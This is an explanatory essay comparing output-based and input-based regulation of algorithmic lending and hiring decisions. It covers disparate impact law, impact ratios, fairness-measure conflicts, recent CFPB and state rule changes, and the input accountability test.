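# Regulating the outputs or the inputs of algorithmic decisions: monitoring, compliance cost and harm

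## The points at which an automated decision can be regulated

Banks, employers, insurers and landlords use algorithms to decide whom to accept and what to charge. The algorithm is usually a statistical model that uses facts about an applicant, such as income and payment history, to produce a score for how likely that person is to repay a loan, do well in a job or file a claim. Credit scoring has worked this way since the mid-twentieth century. Lawmakers worry about such systems mainly because a model can disadvantage groups that anti-discrimination law protects, and because a flawed model repeats its mistake for every applicant it scores, whereas a biased loan officer affects only the applicants that officer handles.

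A government can regulate an automated decision at several points. Under an output rule, a regulator judges a firm by the results of its automated decisions, such as the approval rates of men and women. An input rule limits the data or variables that the model may use. A design-process rule governs how the firm builds and documents the system. In a model test, someone examines the trained model, usually before the firm uses it on real people.

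### One loan, from data to repayment

Suppose a bank wants to automate its car loans. It begins by collecting records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and repayment. These records are skewed because the bank never learned whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. An input rule applies at this stage, and may bar the bank from collecting a fact or giving it to the model. Input rules usually target protected characteristics, which are traits such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. It is harder to deal with proxies, which are permitted variables, or combinations of them, that reveal a protected characteristic. For example, a home address may reveal race in a segregated city.

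The bank's staff then decide what the model should predict (a late payment, a full default, the profit on the loan), which variables it may use, and which past borrowers it should learn from. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that the main danger lies in these human choices, because a model's behavior is very sensitive to them. A design-process rule applies at this point and might require the bank to keep its training data, record why it chose to predict one outcome over another, or check that the past borrowers resemble future applicants. For example, once the European Union's AI Act duties for high-risk systems begin to apply, Article 10 will require these systems' training data to be relevant and representative.

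At the training stage, Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that people often confuse. The "trainer" is a program that searches past records for the formula that best predicts the chosen outcome. The "screener" is the resulting formula, which scores new applicants. Input rules and design-process rules govern what goes into the trainer, while a model test examines the screener. Reading the code will not reveal how the screener treats people, so the tester has to run it on the files of past or invented applicants, change one entry, and see whether the score changes. A loan officer cannot be tested this way. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) point out in *Regulating Algorithms* that when people decide by discretion, there is often no complete policy before someone applies it.

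The bank then uses the screener on real applicants and approves those who score above a cutoff. A regulator can now count approvals by group, so an output rule first applies here. Unlike a model test, the rule also covers what employees do with the score. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (Parkes, Vohra and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which only some judges appeared to use risk scores after Virginia introduced them in criminal sentencing. If a bank's staff override the screener selectively, lending could be uneven even with an even-handed model.

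Months or years later the borrowers repay or default. A regulator worried about reckless lending could judge the bank by its defaults, but these depend on who applied and on the economy as well as the model. Gillis and colleagues warn that a regulator who looks only at realized outcomes may punish a lender for bad luck. A boom can also hide a bad model for years.

The last stage is the decision's effect on the applicant's life. Someone refused a loan may go without the car that would have got them to a better job, or may borrow elsewhere on worse terms. A count of approvals does not measure these effects. The refusal also leaves no repayment record, so the bank cannot discover that it was wrong, and the next model is trained on data that the old one helped to shape. Because of these feedback loops, Parkes and colleagues recommend that firms and regulators track actual outcomes after launch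 and not rely on predictions alone.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, which correspond roughly to the inputs and outputs of a decision. One of them, disparate treatment, means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, for example by marking women down because they are women. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans this in lending, and it covers sex, marital status, race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. For a bank that uses a model, the ban works much like a rule on inputs, since the most obvious way to break it is to include sex as a variable and score women lower for it.

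Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately and is, in the Supreme Court's words, "otherwise unjustified by a legitimate rationale". The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required qualifications for certain jobs, including a high school diploma, that had no bearing on the work and that Black applicants disproportionately lacked. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that Duke Power meant to exclude them. A disproportionate effect does not settle a case by itself, because an employer can defend a requirement by showing that it serves the job.

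Whether a plaintiff can sue over disparate impact depends on the statute. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under the main employment law (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act) and under the Fair Housing Act, and a plurality of the justices accepted them for age discrimination at work. The Court has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. Regulation B, which implements that act, recognized an "effects test" for nearly fifty years, based on committee reports from the 1970s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, reversed that position in a final rule published in April. The rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), provides that the act does not authorize disparate-impact liability. The CFPB reasoned that the act lacks the "effects-based" language that the Court has relied on elsewhere.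 The rule's effective date was July 21, according to a law firm's bulletin, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court to overturn the change, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. New Jersey, however, has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes lenders' objection that avoiding liability for a gap requires them to take race into account, which federal law forbids. For an ordinary car loan in the United States,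 federal regulators therefore now police disparate treatment, and a challenge to a bank's approval rates depends on state law or the outcome of the Massachusetts case.

### Measuring a gap

The standard measure of a gap in selection rates is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening model advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8.

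The federal guidelines on hiring in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) include the four-fifths rule, under which enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. If the model had advanced 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78 and the employer could expect questions from the agencies.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test. Agencies may find adverse impact in a smaller difference if it is significant, under a provision already in the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). They need this discretion because the ratio does not account for sample size. Selection rates of 50% and 40% give a ratio of 0.8 whether there are 100 or 1,000 applicants of each sex. If men and women had equal prospects, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time with 100 of each,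 but less than once in 100,000 tries with 1,000 of each. The ratio can also hide a large difference in rejection rates when most people succeed. If a bank approves 96% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.83, which satisfies the rule, yet the bank rejects women five times as often as men.

The ratio also doesn't identify a cause. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the legal problem as one of attribution. A gap may arise because the screener uses sex, because staff chose to predict an outcome that disadvantages women, because the available variables describe women poorly, or because the groups differ on average for reasons that predate the application, such as worse-funded schools. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining the data and design choices, even when the complaint began with the results.

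Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, had sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and other federal agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Rescission would remove the best-known numerical threshold in US discrimination law, but it would not repeal Title VII or overrule *Griggs*.

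### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

Disparate impact is hard to classify as an output rule because the inquiry starts with results and then turns to whether the firm had good reason to build the system as it did. Gillis and colleagues separate "rule timing", the stage that a rule targets, from "scrutiny timing", the stage at which someone checks compliance. For example, a ban on using race in a credit model targets the stage before training, but a regulator could wait until the bank's loans show a large racial gap before demanding the list of variables. On this analysis, disparate-impact law works in much the same way, because a gap in results prompts a review of how the firm built the system.

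Their scheme has three stages, and not every combination is possible, since nobody can check a result before it exists. Applied to the car loan, it looks like this:

| Stage the rule targets | Check before training | Check between training and use | Check after use begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Regulator reviews the planned variables before granting a license | Assessor confirms before launch that the model uses no banned variable | Regulator looks for banned variables once a gap appears |
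| Between training and use | Impossible | Bank files an explanation of the trained model before launch | Regulator asks whether poor training caused a gap |
| After use begins | Impossible | Impossible | Regulator measures the loans each group received |

Late checking saves money because the regulator inspects only the files of firms whose results look bad. But by then some applicants have already been harmed, and a bank whose results look acceptable may never be inspected. Early checking makes more sense where the data are dangerous in themselves, as with biometric records that thieves could steal. Gillis and colleagues, who also build a formal model of these trade-offs, see the most promise in rules that target the trained model before it is used. They concede that such rules lose their appeal if examining a complex model costs the regulator much more than measuring results. They also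 acknowledge that the stages overlap in practice. For example, a bank that tries its model on a few hundred real customers before the full launch is developing the model and making decisions about people at the same time.

Rules also differ in whether they prescribe conduct or require evaluation. A mandate tells the firm what to do, such as leaving out a variable or making sure the training data represent the applicants. An evaluation obligation requires the firm to investigate something and record its findings. Gillis and colleagues give Article 9 of the AI Act as an example, because it requires a system for identifying and managing foreseeable risks without prescribing the result. Either type can apply at any stage, so "output rule" may mean a limit on the gap between groups or only a duty to measure that gap, as in New York City's audit law for hiring tools. The difference matters to a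 rejected applicant because a firm can fully comply with a duty to measure the gap without narrowing it.

### The choice between outputs and inputs

Parkes and colleagues describe the dispute between the two approaches in their report on a May 2019 workshop at Harvard. The Computing Community Consortium, a US body for computing research, held the workshop for computer scientists, economists, lawyers and business leaders. They observe that discrimination laws forbid certain conduct in lending, housing and hiring without specifying how anyone will monitor compliance. Some people favor regulating outputs, as the four-fifths rule does, while others favor regulating inputs because they consider them easier to monitor. Badly designed rules of either kind cost firms money to comply with and harm individuals.

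The report offered no evidence that inputs are easier to monitor. The claim is somewhat intuitive, because a regulator can read a list of variables on the day a bank submits it, whereas approval rates take time to accumulate and mean little without data on each applicant's race or sex. But the list does not show which variables act as proxies. The workshop did not settle when output rules are preferable to input rules, which part of the process an input rule should govern, or whether regulating algorithms drives firms back to methods that are harder to inspect, such as a loan officer's judgment.

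This dispute suggests three criteria for comparing the rules. Monitorability is how reliably, and at what expense, a regulator or outside auditor can find out whether a firm complies. Compliance cost includes the staff time and audits the rule requires and any accuracy the model loses. Harm left unaddressed is the injury that individuals still suffer when the firm obeys the rule. Parkes and colleagues give a reason to keep this harm separate from any statistic about groups, because two models can have identical error rates but make errors about very different people. If a bank replaced one such model with the other, it would report the same figures to its regulator but deny loans to a different set of creditworthy applicants.

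## The case for regulating outputs

Supporters of output rules start from the harm to the applicant. A woman who pays too much for a loan loses the same money whether the lender's model used her sex, a proxy for it, or records that describe women poorly. Talia Gillis's *The Input Fallacy* (2022) describes a complaint that Goldman Sachs had given a man a credit line twenty times as high as his wife's. The bank replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". That reply is a defense under an input rule, but under an output rule the regulator would set it aside and compare the credit lines of men and women with similar finances.

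An output rule also leaves the firm free to choose its methods. Gillis cites CFPB figures showing that in 2010 about 11% of US adults had no credit record and another 8.3% had records too thin or too old to score. A lender might reach some of these people by counting rent or utility payments, but a regulator that allowed only traditional variables would prevent this. Under an output rule, the lender could try the new variables and would be accountable for the results.

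Regulating outputs also lets a regulator direct enforcement to where the harm is. For example, a regulator with twenty examiners and two thousand lenders can send its examiners to the lenders with the widest gaps in outcomes.

### A simulated mortgage lender

Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, goes further and argues that with machine learning a regulator can no longer tell from a list of variables whether a lender discriminates. She uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that regulators can still do this, and she illustrates her argument with a hypothetical mortgage lender.

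Her data come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which added details of applicants' finances, jobs and properties to the records that lenders must file on mortgage applications. The data cover about 3,000 applications from 1990, with some 40 variables each. They are old, but they combine unusually rich financial detail with each applicant's race, age and marital status.

The records show which applications the lenders approved, but not which borrowers repaid, so Gillis simulated the defaults. She fitted a statistical model that predicts approval from about fifty characteristics, excluding race and ethnicity. She then rescaled its predictions so that the default rate among approved applicants matched a rate that other researchers had reported for real mortgages. Using the resulting probability of default for each applicant, she randomly drew whether that applicant defaulted. She trained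 a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants and used it to predict the risk of 2,000 others. The hypothetical lender charges more to people with a higher predicted risk.

The simulated defaults are therefore a rescaled version of what loan officers decided in 1990. If those officers unfairly penalized a characteristic common among Black applicants, that unfairness appears in the simulation as higher default risk. Gillis acknowledges that the exercise supports no conclusions about actual defaults.

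The lender's algorithm in Gillis's article did not use race, yet it predicted a higher median risk for minority applicants than for white ones. Gillis then tested how accurately the remaining variables predict traits that the law protects, using the "area under the curve" (AUC), which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was above the area's median age and 0.9 for marital status. An AUC of 0.84 means that, given one applicant above the median age and one below it, both picked at random, the model ranks them correctly 84% of the time. These results are the firmest evidence in the article because they rely on applicants' real ages and marital statuses, not on the simulated defaults.

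Removing proxies for race helped only a little. When Gillis dropped race and the ten variables most correlated with it, the gap between the median predicted risks of white and minority applicants narrowed but did not close. Some of the narrowing came from lost information, since a model with fewer variables gives everyone more similar scores. The gap persisted because variables that predict race poorly on their own can predict it well in combination.

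Intuition is also a poor guide to which variables to remove. Gillis concludes that ordinary loan variables identify Black applicants better than zip codes do, although zip codes are the textbook proxy for race. She describes the accuracy curve for the loan variables as higher almost throughout but reports the better AUC (0.86, against 0.79) for zip codes, so the two figures are probably swapped.

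Gillis also tried a permitted list, which limited the lender to a few traditional variables such as income and debt-to-income ratio. The predictions bunched together and became less accurate. She warns that the lost accuracy can hurt the people the rule is meant to protect, because a lender who cannot judge an applicant's risk may refuse the loan.

### When including race narrows the gap

A rule against using race can even widen a gap. Gillis shows this in a hypothetical example, not in the mortgage data. In the example, ability is equally common in all groups and able people default less, but the lender sees only whether an applicant went to college, and colleges discriminate against minority applicants.

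A hypothetical example shows how a race-blind model can overstate the risk of minority applicants. Suppose there are 100 white and 100 minority applicants, and half of each group has high ability. High-ability applicants default 10% of the time and the others 30%, so each group defaults 20% of the time. Forty of the high-ability white applicants went to college but only 20 of the high-ability minority applicants did, and nobody else went. A race-blind model scores all graduates at 10% and all non-graduates at about 24%. The average predicted risk is then 18.6% for white applicants and 21.4% for minority applicants, although the true risks are equal. A model that uses race can account for the many high-ability minority applicants who never got into college. It scores white non-graduates at 26.7% and minority non-graduates at 22.5%, so both groups average 20%.

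Gillis expects including a protected characteristic such as race to widen gaps, rather than narrow them, where that characteristic is itself related to default. She also doubts that a lender could lawfully include race, since setting a price by race looks like disparate treatment even if the lender means well.

Gillis presents the gaps between racial groups only in graphs, so her article shows their direction but not their size. She also cites mortgage research by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, who predicted that machine learning would give more borrowers access to credit and slightly reduce racial differences in acceptance, but raise interest rates for Black and Hispanic borrowers. A single change of method can narrow one gap and widen another, which supports Gillis's view that regulators have to measure the effect because nobody can deduce it from the inputs.

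### The outcome test

Gillis proposes a test in three stages. The lender first chooses its inputs and algorithm without restriction. The regulator then runs the resulting pricing rule on a dataset of hypothetical borrowers, which it can keep secret so that the lender cannot tune the model to it. Finally, the regulator compares the prices the rule assigns to different groups. The regulator can run the trained rule before any customer receives a loan, so the proposal is a model test that judges the model by its results.

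One question for the regulator is whether a lender's pricing rule treats "similarly situated" borrowers alike. A raw gap in prices between groups would not be enough to find against the lender. Suppose the regulator decides that income, debt and payment history are legitimate reasons to charge people differently. It then compares white and Black borrowers who match on all three. If the lender also uses the applicant's type of phone, and this raises prices for Black borrowers relative to matching white borrowers, the lender has to account for the gap. If phone type improves prediction without creating such a gap, the lender may keep using it.

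The result of the test then depends on which characteristics count as legitimate, and Gillis calls this a normative choice. If the regulator accepts every variable that predicts default, the unexplained gap disappears by definition. If it accepts credit scores, the test will not detect any unfairness in the scores.

The regulator can also ask whether a new model widens or narrows gaps compared with the method it replaces. The CFPB has used this kind of comparison with the online lender Upstart. In 2017 it sent Upstart a "no-action letter", an assurance that agency staff do not intend to bring a case. Upstart then compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one, and the CFPB reported in 2019 that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at average interest rates 16% lower. Gillis would raise the baseline over time, because doing better than old practice is a low bar.

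She argues that people still dispute what discrimination law is for, so she sets no threshold for either question and leaves that decision, the hardest one, to the regulator.

### Disparate impact in three steps

US law already has a procedure that begins with results. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) describes its three steps, which courts first developed for employment cases. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice produced a disparity. The defendant may then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

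Suppose a bank's mortgage model approves 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. At the first step of a disparate impact claim, the plaintiffs must show that the model caused the gap. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that caused the disparity. At the second step, the bank replies that the model predicts default better than its old scorecard did. Gillis observes that if any business reason is enough, every gain in accuracy satisfies this step, and the case depends on the third.

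At this step, the plaintiffs look for a less discriminatory algorithm. One often exists because variables contain overlapping information, so many formulas can predict almost equally well while ranking individual applicants differently. The plaintiffs' expert might train two hundred versions on the same records and find one that approves 48% of white and 41% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.85, while the share of approved borrowers who default rises from 3.0% to 3.1%. The court must then decide whether an algorithm with that higher default rate still serves the same purpose. Most rejected applicants cannot take this step because it requires an expert and the bank's data, though some banks run such searches themselves.

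The search appeals to supporters of output rules because the bank gives up little or no accuracy. The search also gives the bank a reason to look for the better model before anyone sues.

### Who applies, and the fear of quotas

A bank's approval rates depend partly on who applies. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 white applicants and 48 of 100 Black applicants, so the ratio of its Black approval rate to its white approval rate is 0.8. It then advertises in Black neighborhoods and attracts 50 more Black applicants with weaker finances, of whom it approves 12. It now lends to 60 Black borrowers instead of 48, but its Black approval rate has fallen to 40% and the ratio to 0.67. A regulator who watched only the ratio would punish the bank for the campaign. The ratio can also be misleading when the economy changes, for example when layoffs hit one group's industries first and its approval rate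 drops under an unchanged model.

Gillis's test avoids this problem because the regulator runs every lender's model on the same fixed set of borrowers. But the test gives the regulator no information about the customers a bank serves or those it never attracted. In their complaint about the new Regulation B, the plaintiffs in the suit Rouzer announced point to rules that stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they placed branches or advertised. A bank that avoids those communities may still have excellent approval rates among the few Black applicants it gets.

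The quota objection is more serious. The cheapest way for a bank to raise its ratio from 0.75 to 0.8 is to lower the cutoff score for Black applicants, which means deciding by race. Lenders cited this dilemma in challenging New Jersey's rule. The Supreme Court has also taken the worry seriously. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. In *Inclusive Communities*, it upheld disparate-impact claims in housing but warned that, without safeguards, they could push defendants toward numerical quotas.

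Defenders reply that disparate-impact law has never required equal rates, since a firm with a good reason for its practice and no better alternative may keep a wide gap. They add that a bank can search for a less discriminatory algorithm without scoring anyone by race. Its developers use race to compare finished models, then apply one formula and one cutoff to everybody. This reply justifies a duty to search, but it is a much weaker defense of a fixed numerical limit, which a firm can be tempted to meet by whatever means is cheapest. It also does not satisfy critics who object to any choice of model based on its racial results, and the reasoning in *Ricci* gives them some support.

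### Measures of fairness that conflict

An output rule needs a measure, and the obvious candidates can contradict one another. Gillis cites two proofs of this, one by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) and one by Alexandra Chouldechova (2017). Applied to lending, the conflict concerns three demands, each of which sounds like a minimum of fairness:

- Approved borrowers from each group repay at the same rate.
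- Applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group.
- Applicants who would default have the same chance of approval in each group.

If two groups differ in the share of members who would repay, and the model makes mistakes, no lender can equalize all three of these rates across the groups: the share of good borrowers who get loans, the share of loans that are repaid, and the share of bad borrowers who get loans. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay in group A and 50 in group B. If the bank lends to 90% of the good borrowers in each group, and 90% of the loans in each group are repaid, it also lends to 8 of the 20 bad borrowers in group A (40%) and 5 of the 50 in group B (10%).

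| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Good borrowers approved | 72 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Total approved | 80 | 50 |
| Share of approved who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Defaulters approved | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The first two demands determine everything else. If 72 good borrowers must make up 90% of group A's loans, the bank has to approve 80 people, and eight of them will default. The same calculation for group B gives five defaults. So a person who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

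In general, let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the bank approves, and *v* the share of approved borrowers who repay. The share of defaulters who get approved is then

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*.

For group A, *f* is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.4, and for group B it is 1 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.1. If *v* and *t* are the same for both groups and *p* differs, *f* must differ, unless the model is perfect (*v* = 1) or approves no good borrowers (*t* = 0). The impact ratio, which is a separate measure, is 50 ÷ 80 = 0.625 here, so a bank that meets two of the three demands exactly still falls far short of four-fifths.

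Reasonable measures can conflict arithmetically, so a firm can fail one because it satisfied another. Critics conclude that an output rule must be arbitrary, but the conflict exists whether or not anybody regulates. A bank that faithfully follows an input rule still ends up with some combination of results on these measures, and nobody has chosen it. Gillis sees making such trade-offs explicit as an advantage of outcome tests. Still, a regulator has to name its measure in advance, and two regulators with different measures could make demands that no lender can meet together.

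### The federal government abandons the effects test

Federal agencies had moved toward regulating inputs before they gave up on disparate impact. In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the Fair Housing Act, proposed letting a lender defend an algorithm against a complaint about its results by showing that it did not rely on close substitutes for protected characteristics. Gillis calls the proposal confused, and the department dropped the sections on algorithms from its final rule in September 2020.

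In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact liability. The order rests on the quota objection that firms will balance outcomes by race to avoid lawsuits. As Gillis, Stacy and colleagues note, it treats such liability as a threat to "meritocracy" and "equality of opportunity". The CFPB complied before changing any regulation. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*, a law firm's bulletin, quotes the agency's report that it had closed the parts of its examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact and terminated existing orders based on it.

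In the final rule, the CFPB traces the amendments to a request for information it issued in 2020. It proposed them in November 2025 and adopted them as proposed on April 22, 2026, after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell. The agency's case against the effects test rests on the wording of the statute. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* reports the agency's observation that the Supreme Court has not allowed disparate-impact claims under every antidiscrimination law. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court relied on a phrase in the Fair Housing Act that makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which it read as a reference to effects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase and forbids creditors to "discriminate against any applicant".

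This is a respectable argument about the text, but it does not address whether lenders can discriminate without using a protected characteristic. The rule leaves disparate treatment as the test, so a lender who removes race from the data and has no intent to discriminate faces little risk of liability under the act, even if the model reconstructs most of the information race would have provided. Gillis's simulation examines this case.

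The same rule made two other changes, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The ban on discouraging applicants now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate, and lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for underserved groups. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule practically eliminates such programs at for-profit lenders. The center is also counsel in the National Urban League's suit, which challenges all three changes and is the second case against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

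*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, Greenberg Traurig's guide for its clients, cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, so neither the new rule nor the old effects test would have a presumption in its favor.

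### What survives

Disparate-impact claims are still available in housing because the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues think it would probably take an act of Congress to remove them. A bank that uses the same kind of model for mortgages and car loans can still face federal disparate-impact claims over the mortgages, whatever happens to the new Regulation B.

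Gillis, Stacy and colleagues explore another route, consumer-protection law, which bans unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAP). A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. An overpriced loan could meet the first condition. The second is plausibly met where the lender keeps its formula secret, since a borrower cannot avoid a penalty for something she does not know the model uses. The third requires the regulator to weigh the harm to some borrowers against cheaper or wider credit for others.

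The paper's main argument is that this unfairness test differs from disparate impact, although some officials have treated the two as the same. Disparate-impact law asks whether the lender had a business reason and whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. The unfairness test weighs total harm against total benefit, so a model that hurts a small group badly and helps many people slightly might pass. But the test also covers injured consumers who don't belong to a protected group. The paper concedes that nobody has settled what counts as a substantial injury from an algorithm, or how to weigh a discriminatory harm against a benefit.

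Federal agencies tried this approach and have largely abandoned it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used its unfairness power against discrimination in a case against Passport, a group of car dealerships. One commissioner dissented, arguing that the FTC's statute is not an antidiscrimination law. The CFPB announced a similar policy for lenders in March 2022. In 2023, a federal court struck down the manual that put the policy into practice, and the agency abandoned its appeal in 2025. The FTC decided this August to stop enforcing disparate impact, so another case like Passport is unlikely for now.

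All fifty states have consumer-protection statutes, which generally let the attorney general sue and in most cases let consumers sue too. Coverage is patchy because industries have lobbied for exemptions. Seven states exclude most lenders and creditors, and twenty-one exempt insurance companies, so in those states the statute may not cover a lender or insurer that sets an unfair price.

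## The case for regulating inputs and the design process

People who want regulators to police inputs often want one of two kinds of rule. Input rules might forbid a lender to use an applicant's marital status, or require it to train its model on records that include enough women. Design-process rules require the lender to look for risks, test for them and keep records, but let it choose the data itself.

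Lawmakers have conflicting reasons for liking these rules. They like input rules because a short, fixed rule is easy to follow, and design-process rules because no fixed rule could fit thousands of different models.

### Why forbid a fact

A ban on using marital status can be written in one sentence, and a lender with no statisticians can comply by deleting a column from its data. An output rule needs a measure of the gap between groups, a comparison group and a threshold, and even people who agree that discrimination is wrong disagree about all three.

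An input ban is also predictable. The lender knows whether a planned model is lawful before it spends money on training, whereas its approval rates depend on who applies next year. Based on conversations with lenders, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2021), law and finance scholars at Berkeley, report that financial firms want to validate a model before committing to it.

A ban also prevents harm before the system scores its first applicant, which matters most when collecting the information is itself harmful. Gillis and colleagues give an example from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Later evidence that the system treated men and women alike would not undo the intrusion.

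The last argument is moral. Some facts should not count against a person even when they are predictive. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer took larger pension contributions from women because women live longer on average. The statistic was correct, but the Supreme Court still found discrimination because many women do not outlive the average man. An output rule can miss this kind of wrong, since a lender could approve every group at the same rate and still mark down one applicant because her income comes from public assistance.

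Input bans are rigid. Gillis and colleagues point out that a regulator writes such a rule before seeing the data or the model, so the ban applies both to variables that widen a gap and to those that would have narrowed it.

A more damaging objection is that lenders can evade the ban by using proxies. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, cite research that identified people's gender almost perfectly from their purchases. A lender with such data loses little information by deleting the column for sex, and the simulated mortgage lender that had no data on race still predicted higher risk for minority applicants. Defenders can fairly reply that the ban stops a lender from using sex on purpose. But if the moral argument is right, it also applies to proxies, so someone needs a way to tell an unfair proxy from a useful variable that happens to differ between groups.

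### The input accountability test

Bartlett and colleagues propose the input accountability test, which they derive from court decisions about imperfect proxies. In redlining, for example, a lender refuses everyone in a mostly Black neighborhood on the assumption that its residents are riskier on average. Even if that were true, creditworthy residents would be penalized for their address.

The leading case is *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which women challenged minimum height and weight requirements for prison officers. The prison argued that the job required strength and that bigger people tend to be stronger. The Supreme Court answered that the prison could have tested strength directly. Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the problem using twelve imaginary applicants, six men and six women, for a job that requires a strength score of 60. A height rule admits all six men, including two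 who are too weak, and rejects all six women, including two who are strong enough. Although height predicts strength in this example, all of the rule's errors favor men.

The test has four steps:

1. Name the target, meaning the quality that the model is supposed to predict, and check that the law accepts it as a reason for unequal results. In lending, courts have accepted creditworthiness.
2. Take past records that contain both the input and the target, and use regression to split the input into a part that the target explains and a leftover part, the residual.
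3. Check whether the residual is correlated with the protected characteristic.
4. If it is, remove the input from the model.

If *x* is the input and *T* the target, step 2 fits *x* = *a* + *bT* + *e*, and step 3 checks whether the residual *e* differs by group. This regression reverses the direction of the lender's own model, which predicts the target from the input, because the tester wants to know what the input contains besides information about the target.

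Suppose a bank knows eight past borrowers' ability to repay on a ten-point scale. The borrowers belong to two groups. The bank is considering two inputs, a savings score and a "store score" based on the shops where the borrower uses a card. For both inputs, the best-fitting line is 10 + 2 × ability.

| Group | Ability to repay | Score the line predicts | Savings score | Residual | Store score | Residual |
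|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 16 | 17 | +1 | 19 | +3 |
| A | 5 | 20 | 19 | −1 | 23 | +3 |
| A | 7 | 24 | 23 | −1 | 25 | +1 |
| A | 9 | 28 | 29 | +1 | 29 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 12 | 13 | +1 | 11 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 16 | 15 | −1 | 15 | −1 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 19 | −1 | 17 | −3 |
| B | 7 | 24 | 25 | +1 | 21 | −3 |

The savings score averages 22 in group A and 18 in group B. Group A's members are also better able to repay (6 against 4 on average), which explains the whole difference, since the residuals average zero in both groups. The savings score passes, although a model that uses it will lend more to group A. The store score averages 24 in group A and 16 in group B. Ability explains only four of those eight points, and the average residual is +2 in group A and −2 in group B. Two borrowers with an ability of 5 have store scores of 23 and 17. The bank would have to drop the store score, even though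 it predicts repayment.

The two-step method is slightly biased toward passing an input, because step 2 attributes to the target any group difference that overlaps with it. A single regression of the store score on both ability and group gives an unexplained gap of 4.8 points.

Bartlett and colleagues tried their test on a simulated prison with 800 employees, about a third of them women. To be 80% sure that the people it hired were strong enough, the prison set a minimum height of 5 feet 10 inches. Of the simulated applicants, 93% of the women and 61% of the men were shorter than that. Those rates do not show that the rule is biased, since the simulated women were weaker on average. But after allowing for strength, female employees were still about 35 percentage points less likely than men to reach the cutoff, so height failed the test. Muscle mass, which the simulation defined as strength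 plus random noise, passed the test.

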